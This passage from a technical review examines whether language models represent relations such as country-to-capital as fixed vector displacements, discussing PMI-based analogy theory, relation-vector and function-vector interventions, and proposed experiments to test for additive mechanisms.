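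v(w) · c(x) = log [ p(x | w) / p(x) ] − log k

Here k is a training setting, and the first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how much more often x appears near w than in the text as a whole. If we subtract Poland's equation from Warsaw's, k and p(x) cancel:

( v(Warsaw) − v(Poland) ) · c(x) = log [ p(x | Warsaw) / p(x | Poland) ]

Suppose that, for every nearby word x, the ratio for Beijing and China equals the ratio for Warsaw and Poland. Then the two difference vectors have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, the two difference vectors must be equal.

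For example, if k = 1 and the context vectors are c(mayor) = (2, 0) and c(pierogi) = (1, 1), the PMI values in the table determine the word vectors.

| Word | PMI with "mayor" | PMI with "pierogi" | Word vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0 | 3 | (0, 3) |
| Warsaw | 2 | 3 | (1, 2) |
| China | −2 | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| Beijing | 0 | −1 | (0, −1) |

"Mayor" is about seven times (e²) as common near Warsaw as near Poland, and the same holds for Beijing and China. "Pierogi" is equally common near both words of each pair. The difference vectors for both pairs are (1, −1), calculated only from counts of nearby words. If "pierogi" had a PMI of 4 with Warsaw instead of 3, Warsaw's vector would be (1, 3) and the cosine between the two differences would fall to 0.71.

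Much the same algebra applies to unembedding vectors, with whole prompts in place of nearby words. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, proved that two unembedding differences are parallel if and only if the log odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the other's in every context. (This covers only the part of the space that affects the probabilities.)

The two differences can be equal only if Warsaw's lead over Beijing equals Poland's lead over China after every prompt. But "In 1955 the Soviet Union and its allies signed the" should favour "Warsaw" over "Beijing" because of the Warsaw Pact, without favouring "Poland" over "China" nearly as much. Real unembedding differences can therefore be only roughly parallel.

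### Where the ratios match

*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) separates the ways the ratios can fail to match into error terms. One term measures how differently the pair Warsaw and China and the pair Beijing and Poland predict the surrounding words. The others measure how far the words within each pair depend on each other. For instance, if Beijing and Poland appear together more often than their separate frequencies predict, the parallelogram is distorted unless Warsaw and China do so to a similar degree.

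The fit also cannot be perfect, because a few hundred dimensions are too few to reproduce a table with a row and a column for every word. Allen and Hospedales assume that compressing the table roughly preserves sums of its columns. This holds exactly for a least-squares fit, but they did not prove it for word2vec. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that this account lacks systematic evidence that it holds in practice.

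Ethayarajh and colleagues assume instead that the error is small for frequent pairs. With their Wikipedia vectors, accuracy was 95.4% on analogies about common capitals, which appear near their countries' names a median of 3,436.5 times, and 9.2% on analogies about currencies, for which the median was 19. They also expect ambiguous words to cause failures, since a word's counts combine all its senses. Analogy accuracy depends on much besides parallelism, so these results are better evidence that frequency matters than that the theory is right.

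Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, suggest why the ratios should match. In their model, a word is a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal, and each attribute affects the surrounding words independently. Independent effects multiply, so the log of how often two words occur together, relative to chance, is a sum with one term per attribute. If Warsaw differs from Poland in a single attribute, and Beijing differs from China in the same one, all the other terms cancel when one word's logs are subtracted from the other's in each pair. Both pairs then have the same log ratios, and the parallelogram is exact.

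The parallelograms in this model persist despite noise and the random removal of most of the vocabulary. They also persist without direct evidence of the relation. When Korchinski and colleagues set the Wikipedia co-occurrence counts for all the related pairs in a category to zero, accuracy barely fell. A word's vector depends on its counts with thousands of other words, so removing one count hardly changes it. Countries and capitals could therefore have parallel differences even if no country appeared near its own capital in the corpus, which suggests that the geometry does not depend on text that states the facts.

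The poor results for currencies seem to conflict with this, but rare words probably have unreliable co-occurrence counts with all words, not just with their partners. Frequency appears to matter in larger models too. Lee and colleagues cite 2025 work by Merullo and others, who found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones such as company and CEO.

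### The contrastive-loss result

Ri and colleagues showed that parallel differences don't require word2vec's objective. They trained word vectors with a contrastive loss, which moves the vectors of words that occur together closer and pushes the others apart. At the optimum, each word's vector points along a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors, minus the average of all word vectors.

The condition for parallel differences uses subtraction instead of ratios. For every word x, p(x | Warsaw) − p(x | Poland) must be the same multiple ζ of p(x | Beijing) − p(x | China). If ζ is 1, the four words form a parallelogram. Otherwise the differences are parallel but of unequal length, which gives a trapezoid. (The method rescales all vectors to length 1, so this also seems to require that the four averages have similar lengths beforehand.)

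The resulting vectors had a pairing consistency of 0.677 on BATS, compared with 0.675 for word2vec and 0.667 for GloVe, another method based on co-occurrence. Ri and colleagues also tested the condition on Wikipedia counts by computing the cosine between the two lists of differences in probability. The cosines were clearly higher for true analogies than for shuffled ones, so some of the parallelism can be measured in the text before training. Ri and colleagues showed that pulling and pushing is sufficient for parallel differences, but they did not establish whether it is necessary.

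### Latent concepts and gradient descent

Jiang and colleagues, whose Llama 2 measurements appeared earlier, developed a theory of next-token prediction that describes language with hidden binary concepts. Each token corresponds to a value for every concept, while a context fixes some values and leaves the others unknown. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the model has to learn the probability of each gender given royalty.

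Their explanation partly repeats the ratio argument. If the log odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are, all the male-to-female differences are parallel within the subspace those contexts span. This holds if the concepts are independent. If gender depends on other concepts, the differences may spread over several dimensions.

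The argument does not cover contexts that settle the gender, because one of the two probabilities is then zero and the log odds are infinite. Here Jiang and colleagues turn to gradient descent. Let f₁ be the vector of a context that requires a female word, f₀ the vector of one that requires a male word, and Δ the difference vector of a male–female pair. They study a simplified loss:

exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

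This loss falls towards zero as Δ · f₁ grows and Δ · f₀ becomes more negative. Many directions of Δ would achieve that, but gradient descent converges to one of them. Suppose f₁ = (1, 1) and f₀ = (−1, 1). For Δ = (x, y), the loss is exp(−x − y) + exp(−x + y), so training keeps increasing x and pushes y towards zero. The loss function is the same for every pair, so all the difference vectors approach the direction (1, 0), wherever they started.

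If training also adjusts the context vectors f₁ and f₀, and all the vectors start at right angles with suitable lengths, the pairs' unembedding differences align with f₁ − f₀ as well as with each other. This case is idealised.

The simulations used three to seven concepts with randomly generated dependencies. The average cosine was between 0.97 and 1.00 among unembedding differences for the same concept, and between 0.97 and 0.99 between those differences and context differences. The concepts did not need to be independent for the differences to align. Training with the Adam optimiser produced a similar pattern.

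In these simulations, each context had its own learned vector in a lookup table. No layers could add anything to a representation of the source, yet the cosines between context differences and unembedding differences were close to 1. Such high cosines can therefore arise without an additive step, which is a problem for any test that treats them as a sign of addition, although a captured feedforward output is a different kind of vector from a difference between contexts.

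Llama 2's mean cosine for matching pairs was 0.042, far below these values. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension. They still regard the partial alignment as strong validation, which seems to overstate the evidence, since class promotion could also produce that alignment. The theorem about gradient descent covers only one subproblem of next-token prediction, while a real model must solve a vast number of them with the same vectors.

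### Why the differences stay imperfect

More recent work studies how parallel the differences become when training has to fit more than one concept. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified next-token predictor and argues that concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics, the directions along which those statistics vary most. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a formula for the final cosine in a small linear network.

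Their data have two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. The quantity of interest is the cosine between the square-minus-circle difference for red objects and the same difference for blue ones. It is below 1 if shape and colour interact, so that a red square is more than the sum of red and square. Let ν be the strength of this interaction relative to the strength of shape itself. For the trained network's hidden layer,

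cosine = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = √( ν(inputs) × ν(targets) )

If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the final cosine is 1. If ν is 1 for the inputs and 0.25 for the targets, the shape differences have a cosine of 0 in the inputs and 0.6 in the targets. In the trained network, their cosine is 0.33, and further training does not raise it.

For capitals, the interaction would be whatever is specific to Warsaw beyond its being Polish and a capital, such as its association with the Warsaw Pact. This suggests that training may normally end with modest cosines between difference vectors. However, the formula is not suitable for predicting these cosines in a language model, because it describes hidden representations in a linear network trained with squared error on symmetrical data. Yang and colleagues also found that common nonlinearities weaken the parallelism and that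 depth strengthens it.

### What the theories leave open

All these theories start from the statistics of the data and how training fits the model to them. They don't describe how a transformer's layers turn a prompt about Poland into the final hidden state. Lee and colleagues note that Jiang and colleagues' guarantees, like Park and colleagues' proof, cover only the last layer.

Two transformers could have the same unembedding vectors and output probabilities even if one finds a capital by adding a fixed vector to a representation of the country and the other retrieves each capital as a separate fact. Their difference vectors would have identical concentration and pairing consistency, so neither score could distinguish the two models. The theories can explain why the difference vectors would share a direction, but they leave open whether the model finds capitals by addition.

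Parallel differences would, however, make addition an efficient way to answer. In the table above, adding (1, −1) turns Poland's vector into Warsaw's and China's into Beijing's. A layer could add this one vector instead of storing nearly 200 separate associations, provided that the hidden state represented countries in a compatible form. Training adjusts the layers and the unembedding vectors together, so the layers could come to depend on the regularity, and training could then preserve it because it helps prediction. An additive mechanism is therefore more plausible for a relation with parallel differences than for one whose differences point in unrelated directions. GPT-2 probably had little parallel structure for such a mechanism to use on encyclopedic relations, since its pairing consistency on them was close to chance.

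## Cases where adding one vector produces the related word

In the best-known intervention relevant to the addition claim, Merullo and colleagues (2023) inserted the vector from their Poland prompt into unrelated text. Their most detailed results come from GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that is very small by current standards. Later studies found some of the same patterns in newer models, but none of those discussed below repeated the intervention.

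### The source appears before the target

Merullo and colleagues used the logit lens to follow each prediction through the model, reading the last position's hidden state after every layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes that the final normalisation does not quite suit the hidden states of earlier layers, so the readings there are approximate.

Merullo and colleagues gave each prompt one worked example and tested three tasks: naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, capitalising colour words, and putting 1,567 verbs into the past tense. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. In the early layers, neither the source nor the target ranked high. Then the source rose, and about two thirds of the way through the model the target overtook it, so the two curves formed an X. These curves are averages over the prompts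 that the model answered correctly. The X was clearer in deeper models, perhaps because they have more layers at which to measure.

When the prompt already contained the answer, the source word no longer appeared before the target. For example, "Warsaw" went straight to first place after a prompt that stated Poland's capital. Removing feedforward layers also did much less damage. With 24 of them removed, BLOOM's accuracy on colour words fell by 17% when it could copy the answer and by 73% when it had to capitalise the word itself. The feedforward layers therefore matter for the step from source to target, although removing so many at once shows little about what any one of them adds.

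Three further relations lacked the pattern: person to nationality, country to language, and animal to category. None is one-to-one, which makes them hard to represent as a fixed displacement, but noun plurals are one-to-one and mostly lacked the pattern too. GPT-2 Medium still answered 73% of the nationality questions and 71% of the language questions correctly, compared with 22% for third-person verbs and 12% for adjectives with "un-", both of which showed the pattern. So the model often finds a related word without the source word appearing first.

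Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found the same order in GPT-2 small using prompts without a worked example. The country became prominent at layer 9 of 12 (counting from 0), and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They reported similar stages in larger GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B. Because they plotted probabilities instead of ranks, they also noticed that both words became much less probable in GPT-2 small's last two layers.

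None of this shows that the model adds a fixed vector, because a layer that retrieved "Warsaw" as a separate fact while "Poland" was still in the hidden state would produce the same X.

### Inserting the captured vector

Merullo and colleagues tested the intervention on strings of random words in which a country recurs at regular intervals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The string stops just before the country would appear again, so the model is about to predict "China", and nothing in the text suggests capital cities. They then replaced each feedforward output in the last six layers (18 to 23) with the vector from the Poland prompt. They did the same with one vector for capitalising and one for the past tense.

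| Task | Target ranked first | No real effect | No real effect, second word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.3% | about 37% | about 20% (US states) |
| Capitalising | 53.5% | about 4% | about 5% (words other than colours) |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% | about 22% (irregular verbs) |

The 21.3% of capitals ranked first understates the average result. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the target's rank) rose from about 1/10 to about 1/3. First places contribute 0.213 to that mean, so the remaining targets averaged about 0.15, equivalent to roughly seventh place in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model barely knows the capital in many of the failed cases.

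These figures compare the intervention with the intact model, so they don't separate the effect of adding the vector from that of discarding six feedforward outputs. An experiment on letter case does. On questions whose answer was a capitalised colour, removing the feedforward parts from the top third of the model reduced accuracy from 41% to 4.5%. Putting the capitalising vector in their place raised it to 29.5%, so one constant vector restored most of the lost accuracy.

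If the vector is a displacement, subtracting it should turn "Brown" back into "brown". Merullo and colleagues report that subtraction does lowercase words, but their accuracy figures support this only indirectly. When the answer needed a capital letter, subtracting the vector reduced accuracy to 0%, which any sufficiently harmful vector could do. When the answer was in lower case, both adding and subtracting the vector reduced accuracy, though adding it did so more, as expected if the vector is a displacement. The researchers tested subtraction only for letter case. A more convincing test would prime the model with "Warsaw", subtract the vector that maps countries to their capital cities, and check whether the model outputs "Poland".

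They also tested the capitals vector on plain questions without a worked example. GPT-2 Medium usually begins its reply to such a question with "The", even though "Poland" ranks first in several late layers. Inserting the vector at layers 19 to 23 increased the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%. Because the question already mentions capitals, the vector may have done little more than make the model answer with a bare name.

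The method transferred only partly to GPT-J. It worked well for capitalising words, but its effects on the past-tense and capital-city tasks were weak. The choice of layers may explain this, since Merullo and colleagues had to find suitable ones by hand. It is also possible that GPT-J solves these tasks less uniformly.

### How far the results support a displacement

If relation vectors act as displacements, adding a constant vector when the source is present should produce the target, and it often does. The vector came from a prompt about Poland but promoted "Beijing", so it can't simply be a stored copy of "Warsaw".

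But the intervention was much stronger than the model's own step. Replacing a single feedforward output raised the target's rank by about the same amount at any layer from 18 onwards, but did not bring it to the top. Merullo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model normally makes several similar updates in a row. Because one replacement was not enough, the reported success rates come from six copies of the vector. In the earlier example, where Poland led by 8 logits and one copy of r shifted the gap by 3, six copies would shift it by 18 (ignoring the final normalisation). A vector that is too weak to explain the model's own answer could therefore succeed in this experiment.

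The attention sublayers also kept running. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the same three researchers traced how GPT-2 Medium answers questions about capitals and found seven attention heads that attend to the country and promote its capital. Four of them are in layers 19 to 21, within the range of the intervention. The inserted vector changes the hidden states that these heads read, so it could act as a cue to retrieve Beijing from the earlier mentions of China, much as function vectors in earlier layers seem to trigger later components.

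A constant vector's direct effect on the logits favours the same capitals for every country, so something else has to single out Beijing. In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found a likely source, an attention head in layer 9 that turns country vectors into capitals even when it receives only the country's embedding vector. Just before the feedforward part of layer 10 acts, the hidden state has a cosine of 0.213 with the country's unembedding vector and 0.197 with the capital's, so the feedforward part may only have to make a small change to put the capital ahead.

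### The missing cosine

For the cosine that Merullo and colleagues left out, Lv and colleagues provide the closest substitute. They approximated each feedforward output m as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs aᵢ and the hidden state x entering the layer, plus a vector b that is the same for every prompt:

m ≈ b + Σ wᵢ aᵢ + w x

If the model adds a constant displacement, b should contain it. The test measures the cosine between the difference vector and the projection of b onto the plane containing u(source) and u(target). For capitals, this cosine was 0.946 in GPT-2 small, 0.661 in GPT-2 medium, 0.821 in GPT-2 large and 0.882 at layer 19 of Llama-2-7B.

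These numbers are weaker support for the vector-match claim than they look, because the projection discards everything outside a single plane. Within a plane, a random direction has a cosine above 0.66 with a given vector about 27% of the time, and above 0.946 about 10% of the time. A vector that only promotes the target, raising its logit and leaving the source's unchanged, can score just as well. If the source's and target's unembedding vectors have equal length and a cosine of s, the projection of such a vector has a cosine of √((1 + s)/2) with their difference, which is 0.89 for s = 0.6.

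The complete feedforward output does much worse. In GPT-2 small, its cosines with the country's and the capital's unembedding vectors were only 0.048 and 0.034, so roughly 5% of its length lies in the plane they span. The part in that plane had a cosine of 0.361 with the difference vector. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.361 gives a cosine of about 0.02 in the full space, if these averages describe a typical prompt. Random vectors in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions often have a higher cosine, since the standard deviation is 0.036. The constant part b could match better than the whole output, but Lv and colleagues give its cosine only after projection.

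One layer in OPT-1.3B behaved differently. On a prompt about England's capital, the projected constant part of this layer had a cosine of 0.78 with the difference between "not" and "England", but only 0.10 with the difference between "London" and "England". The layer was replacing the country with a safe continuation ("the capital of England is not ..."), and any benefit to "London" was a by-product. A target word can therefore replace its source in the layer readings without any displacement towards the target.

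### Newer models and a trained example

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied the layer-reading method to Llama 3 and OLMo models answering two-step questions, such as finding the capital of a landmark's country. The intermediate word sometimes appeared between the source and the answer, but the model sometimes reached the right answer with no sign of it. For each task, they also fitted a translation from the sources' embedding vectors to the unembedding vectors of the answers' first tokens. In Llama 3 3B, the better the translation predicted new answers, the less the intermediate word tended to appear (r² = 0.65 across tasks).

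This suggests that the geometry of the vocabulary is related to how the model computes an answer, but displacements may not be the reason. When asked for the birth year of a film's director, the model almost never surfaced the director, and the first tokens of birth years are probably so similar that one vector would predict them fairly well for any film. Fitting the translation to shuffled answers would show how much the pairing matters. Khandelwal and Pavlick also caution that layer readings alone are not proof that the model uses the information found in them.

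Feucht and colleagues raised the accuracy of hidden-state analogies in Llama-2-7b from 47% to 80% by first multiplying the hidden states by the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings. So a relation may be closer to a fixed displacement in the part of the hidden state that these heads read than in the whole hidden state. However, the researchers compared saved hidden states and did not add anything to a running model.

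The clearest additive mechanism is in a small transformer from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained the model, which had one layer and one attention head, on invented entities in two groups with matching internal relations. Given an entity and a special relation token, it had to name the entity's counterpart in the other group, including for pairs it had not seen in training. As it learned to do this, the relation token attended more to the source entity, and the cosine between the relation token's embedding vector and u(target) − e(source) increased. The model apparently copies the source's vector to the last position, where it is added to the relation token's vector, and the sum approximates the target's vector.

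Training can therefore produce addition of this kind. The cosine is weaker evidence of it than it seems, because it uses a mixed difference and would also rise if the relation token merely pointed from one group to the other. In Gemma 2, Minegishi and colleagues found that the hidden states of counterparts moved closer together in the later layers, as the right answer became more probable. This does not show that the pairs share a displacement, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational.

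### Removing and isolating the displacement

A component-removal test would connect the cosine to the intervention. If v is a displacement direction of length 1, any relation vector splits into a part along v and a remainder at right angles to it:

r = (r · v) v + r⊥

The experimenter adds only the part of r along the displacement, (r · v) v, in one run and only the remainder, r⊥, in another, then compares both with the full vector. If r works as a displacement, the part along v should produce the target word and the remainder should fail. If the remainder works equally well, r acts through later layers, and its cosine with the displacement doesn't explain the effect.

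Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, ran the removal half of this test on a different task, choosing which software tool to call. They took the difference between the average hidden states for two tools and removed the part along a direction built from the output weights of the tools' names. In Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, 92–100% of the successful switches between tools still worked after the removal at the middle layers where the full vector had its largest advantage over the output direction. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) used the same kind of removal for a direction taken from hidden states just before the answer, and steering weakened consistently.

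The last-layer result follows almost directly from arithmetic, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that layer. Adding a vector there with no component along the difference vector can't change the gap between the two logits, except through the normalisation's rescaling. For words, the informative tests add the vector at earlier layers, one layer at a time. Repeating these tests with all later attention and feedforward outputs frozen at their original values would show how much of the effect depends on how the later layers respond.

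The test needs different choices of v for removal and insertion. For removal, v can be the tested pair's own difference vector, with the normalisation gains included, because this makes the direct effect on that pair's gap zero. For insertion, v should be the average difference vector of the other pairs, because the tested pair's own vector contains u(target) and inserting it would supply the answer.

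The length of the added vector also matters. In the earlier example, r has length 50 and a cosine of 0.05 with a difference vector v of length 2. The part of r along v has length 2.5 and raises the target by 5 logits relative to the source. Removing that part leaves a remainder of length 49.9, so rescaling the remainder to the original length, as Wu and colleagues did, changes almost nothing. Stretching the isolated part to length 50 would raise the target by 100 logits, but that would be no evidence about what r does at its original length.

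To rule out the possibility that the displacement only promotes the target class as a whole, the experimenter can instead add the mean of the target-class vectors from the other pairs, scaled to the same length. If this mean produces the right capital as often as the isolated displacement does, subtracting the source doesn't improve the result.

Success on random-word strings would not show whether the model adds the displacement when it answers a normal question. To test that, the experimenter can ask a normal question about Poland and delete the part of each late feedforward output that lies along the average displacement of the other countries. Deleting the part along u(Warsaw) − u(Poland) would not be a fair test, because every mechanism that produces "Warsaw" shifts the final hidden state in that direction. The average displacement contains much less that is specific to Warsaw. If the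 model retrieves each capital as a separate fact, it should mostly still answer "Warsaw" after the deletion, but if it relies on one shared step, it should go back to answering "Poland".

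## Relation vectors that work without matching a displacement

Function vectors work much earlier in the model than Merullo and colleagues' captured vector, which worked in the last quarter of GPT-2 Medium. Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors are not displacements between word vectors. They added each function vector once, at its original length, to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model. On prompts with a query word but no worked examples, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only queries that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary text. After "When you think of" and a country's name, GPT-J named the capital within ten tokens 7.4% of the time without the vector and 72.4% with it.

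Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think that these vectors trigger a computation in later layers instead of moving one word's vector to another's. The vectors work for relations that no fixed displacement could represent. A vector built to promote the same words works less well. The original vectors also have almost no effect when added in late layers.

### Antonyms and other cycles

If "opposite" were a fixed displacement v, adding v to the vector for "big" would give the vector for "small", and adding v again would give the vector for "big". So 2v = 0, and v must be zero. The same argument applies to longer cycles, such as "next day", which leads from Monday back to Monday in seven steps.

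This proof assumes that the sum equals the target's vector exactly, but a model only needs the target to have the highest logit. The argument can be extended to cover this. Let δ = u(small) − u(big), and let h(big) and h(small) be the final hidden states for the two prompts. If v acts only through its direct logit effect, both answers are right only if

δ · (h(big) + v) > 0 and δ · (h(small) + v) < 0

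Together these imply δ · h(big) > δ · h(small), which does not involve v. Even before v is added, the model must favour "small" over "big" more strongly on the prompt about "big" than on the prompt about "small". A model that tends to repeat the query word has the opposite preference, so no fixed vector can correct both answers. For a longer cycle, v also cancels because the difference vectors sum to zero.

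Todd and colleagues' examples from GPT-J fit this reasoning fairly well. Without a function vector, the model usually repeated the query in cyclic tasks, answering "Sunday" to "Sunday" and "December" to "December". With the "next item" vector, it answered "Monday" and "January" instead, and also answered "Tuesday" to "Monday" and "February" to "January". With the "previous item" vector, it answered "Saturday" to "Sunday" and "November" to "December".

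The accuracy figures are less conclusive. A fixed displacement can get one order of every antonym pair right, so it could score 50% on a list that contains both orders of each pair. GPT-J's antonym accuracy was 48.2%. A displacement could also get all but the last of the seven steps between weekdays right. A stricter test would count an antonym pair as correct only if the same vector at the same layer works in both orders, and a cycle only if every step works.

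The argument rules out a pure displacement only for cyclic relations. The capital relation is not cyclic, because Warsaw's capital is not Poland. Extending the conclusion to such relations requires further evidence, such as the fact that their function vectors come from the same heads as those of cyclic relations and work best at similar layers. An antonym vector could also still have a component that acts directly, for example by raising the logits of adjectives in general while later layers choose the right one.

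Cosines cannot show whether relation vectors for antonyms act as displacements. If a list contains both orders of every pair, each pair gives two opposite difference vectors. Their cosines with any relation vector cancel, so the mean cosine is exactly 0 for every model.

### Rebuilding a vector from its vocabulary

Applying GPT-J's final normalisation and unembedding vectors directly to a function vector often produces words of the right kind. For capitals, the top five tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". To test whether promoting such words explains the function vector's effect, Todd and colleagues trained a new vector to produce the same probabilities, either for the top 100 tokens alone or for the whole vocabulary. They then added this vector to the model in place of the original.

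| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 tokens are not enough for most tasks. This is unsurprising for antonyms, because the original vector's top tokens were words about opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", rather than possible answers.

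The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so a perfect match on every token would normally recover the original vector's direction. The matches were close but not perfect, and the remaining error must lie mainly in directions that barely affect the token probabilities. If that error causes the loss of accuracy, later layers are using those directions, which would support Todd and colleagues' view. But because the final normalisation removes length, the training objective doesn't ensure that the new vector is as long as the original, and some of the lost accuracy could come from a difference in length. Rescaling each new vector to the original's length would remove this problem.

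Capitals are the exception, since matching more tokens lowered the score from 58.1% to 29.0%. The drop may be partly noise, because the standard deviations over repeated runs were 18.5 and 15.1 percentage points. But 58.1% is a high score for a vector trained to promote just 100 tokens. Many of those tokens are presumably capitals, so the result suggests that indicating the class of answers early on is often enough for later layers to produce the right one.

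Neither copy directly tests the displacement hypothesis, which also predicts that the vector lowers the source's logit. A closer test would take the average difference vector of other country–capital pairs, scale it to the function vector's length, add it at the same layer, and compare the two vectors' accuracy.

Two examples in an appendix are better evidence that later layers respond to the vector. On a prompt about South Africa, the capitals vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the first token of "Pretoria", by 4.7, and the fifth-largest increase for any token was 3.7. On a prompt about Syria, it raised "Damascus" by 4.9, and the fifth-largest increase was 3.8. Neither token was among the top five on the other country's prompt. The vector therefore raised "Pret" relative to "Damascus" by at least 1.0 on the first prompt and lowered it by at least 1.1 on the second. A fixed direct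 effect would change this gap by the same amount on both prompts, apart from the final rescaling. These are only two prompts, but the calculation would be easy to repeat for every pair of countries.

### Why the effect fades in late layers

In most of Todd and colleagues' tests, accuracy was highest when they added the vector in early or middle layers and fell sharply when they added it more than about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the drop came after layer 48. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also found the strongest effects in middle layers, using averaged hidden states.

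If the later layers did not respond to the vector, it would reach the end of the model unchanged and have the same effect no matter which layer the researchers added it to. So if a vector works at layer 9 but not at layer 25, most of its effect at layer 9 must come from how the layers in between respond to it. This holds even if hidden states grow longer through the model.

However, that growth makes the late failure weaker evidence about the vector's direction. Suppose a function vector has length 20, and the hidden state has length 40 at layer 9 and 400 at layer 25. The vector is half as long as the hidden state at layer 9 but only a twentieth as long at layer 25. Layers normalise their inputs, so later layers respond less to the same vector, and its direct effect may also be too small to change the answer. Multiplying the vector by ten at layer 25 would restore the original proportion.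 If it then produced the right capitals, its direction would be suitable for direct use. The test would again need an equally long control, such as a vector for another relation.

Nadaf came close to running this test. He computed a new vector at every layer by taking the difference between average hidden states with and without worked examples, then tried multiplying it by factors from 0.5 to 5. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer was on average 6.5 for capitals and 11.0 for antonyms. Vector length alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why early layers work best, although these averages don't show how badly the stronger late-layer vectors performed.

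Some vectors avoid the late drop. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find the vector that made correct answers most probable when added at a chosen layer. On seven tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, these trained vectors outperformed function vectors at every layer. The gap was largest in late layers, where the trained vectors still had a useful effect. Late layers can therefore use an added vector, but function vectors apparently have the wrong direction or length.

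Yang and colleagues also found that later layers transform an added vector almost linearly, though these layers contain many nonlinear parts. They rotate a vector added at an early layer towards the unembedding vectors of the task's answer words, but mostly rescale one added at a late layer. Much of this happens through the matrices that determine what attention heads write. A function vector could therefore have a low cosine with the difference vectors at layer 9 and become much better aligned with the answers by the last layer. This supports Todd and colleagues' claim that later layers are essential but weakens their inference that the processing must be nonlinear.

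There are two reasons not to conclude that the trained vectors are displacements. First, four of the seven tasks were classification tasks with a few possible labels, so good average accuracy in late layers is weak evidence about choosing among nearly 200 capitals. Second, if later layers applied the same linear map on every prompt, they would turn the function vector into one fixed vector at the end, and by the earlier argument about antonyms, reversing both "big" and "small" would still require a preference already in the hidden states. More likely, the map depends on the prompt, for example because attention heads attend to different words, even if it is nearly linear in the added vector.

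### How a vector can work with a cosine of zero

Multiplication inside a later layer is one way for a fixed vector to reverse both members of an antonym pair. Suppose one entry of the hidden state, s, is 1 for "big" and −1 for "small", and another entry, q, is normally 0. The relation vector changes q to 1. A later layer multiplies the two entries and adds −2qs to s:

new s = s − 2qs

The model changes nothing when q is 0, and turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big" when q is 1. The relation vector is at right angles to the difference vector for both changes, so the cosine is 0, yet both answers depend on the relation vector. This small model also reproduces Todd and colleagues' other observations. Applying the unembedding vectors directly to the relation vector does not produce the answer, and adding the relation vector after the layer that multiplies has no effect.

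Real models contain such multiplications. In many recent models, including the Llama family, each feedforward neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the hidden state. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama answers questions such as what time is four hours after 18:00. For one neuron, the first number was large when the starting hour was a multiple of 5, and the second was large when the number of hours to add left a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore responds to particular combinations of starting hour and hours to add. Other neurons mixed the two inputs less neatly, and the experiment did not involve function vectors. But it shows that feedforward layers can combine a source and an operation in a way that a fixed addition cannot.

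In another account, the added vector acts as a worked example. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, analysed simplified transformers trained on prompts with source–target examples. The vector that formed before each target was a weighted sum of the examples, with the sources in one part and the targets in another. Later layers used it as if it were a single example. If large models do something similar, capitals would appear in a decoded function vector because it blends the example answers, not because it is the difference between capitals and countries.

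Under this account, a single added vector should fail on some one-to-one mappings that a prompt with several examples can convey. Dong and colleagues constructed such tasks and confirmed the failure in practical language models. They also improved performance on various tasks by adding several vectors to prompts that contained examples. The theory covers attention without softmax and a simple regression problem, so it is at best an approximation for a model that has already learned thousands of capitals.

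In all of these mechanisms, if the cosine is low and the direct logit effect, r · d, is too small to close the gap between source and target, then r does not act as a direct displacement at that layer. But r may still cause the answer through later layers, and the cosine does not measure how strongly.

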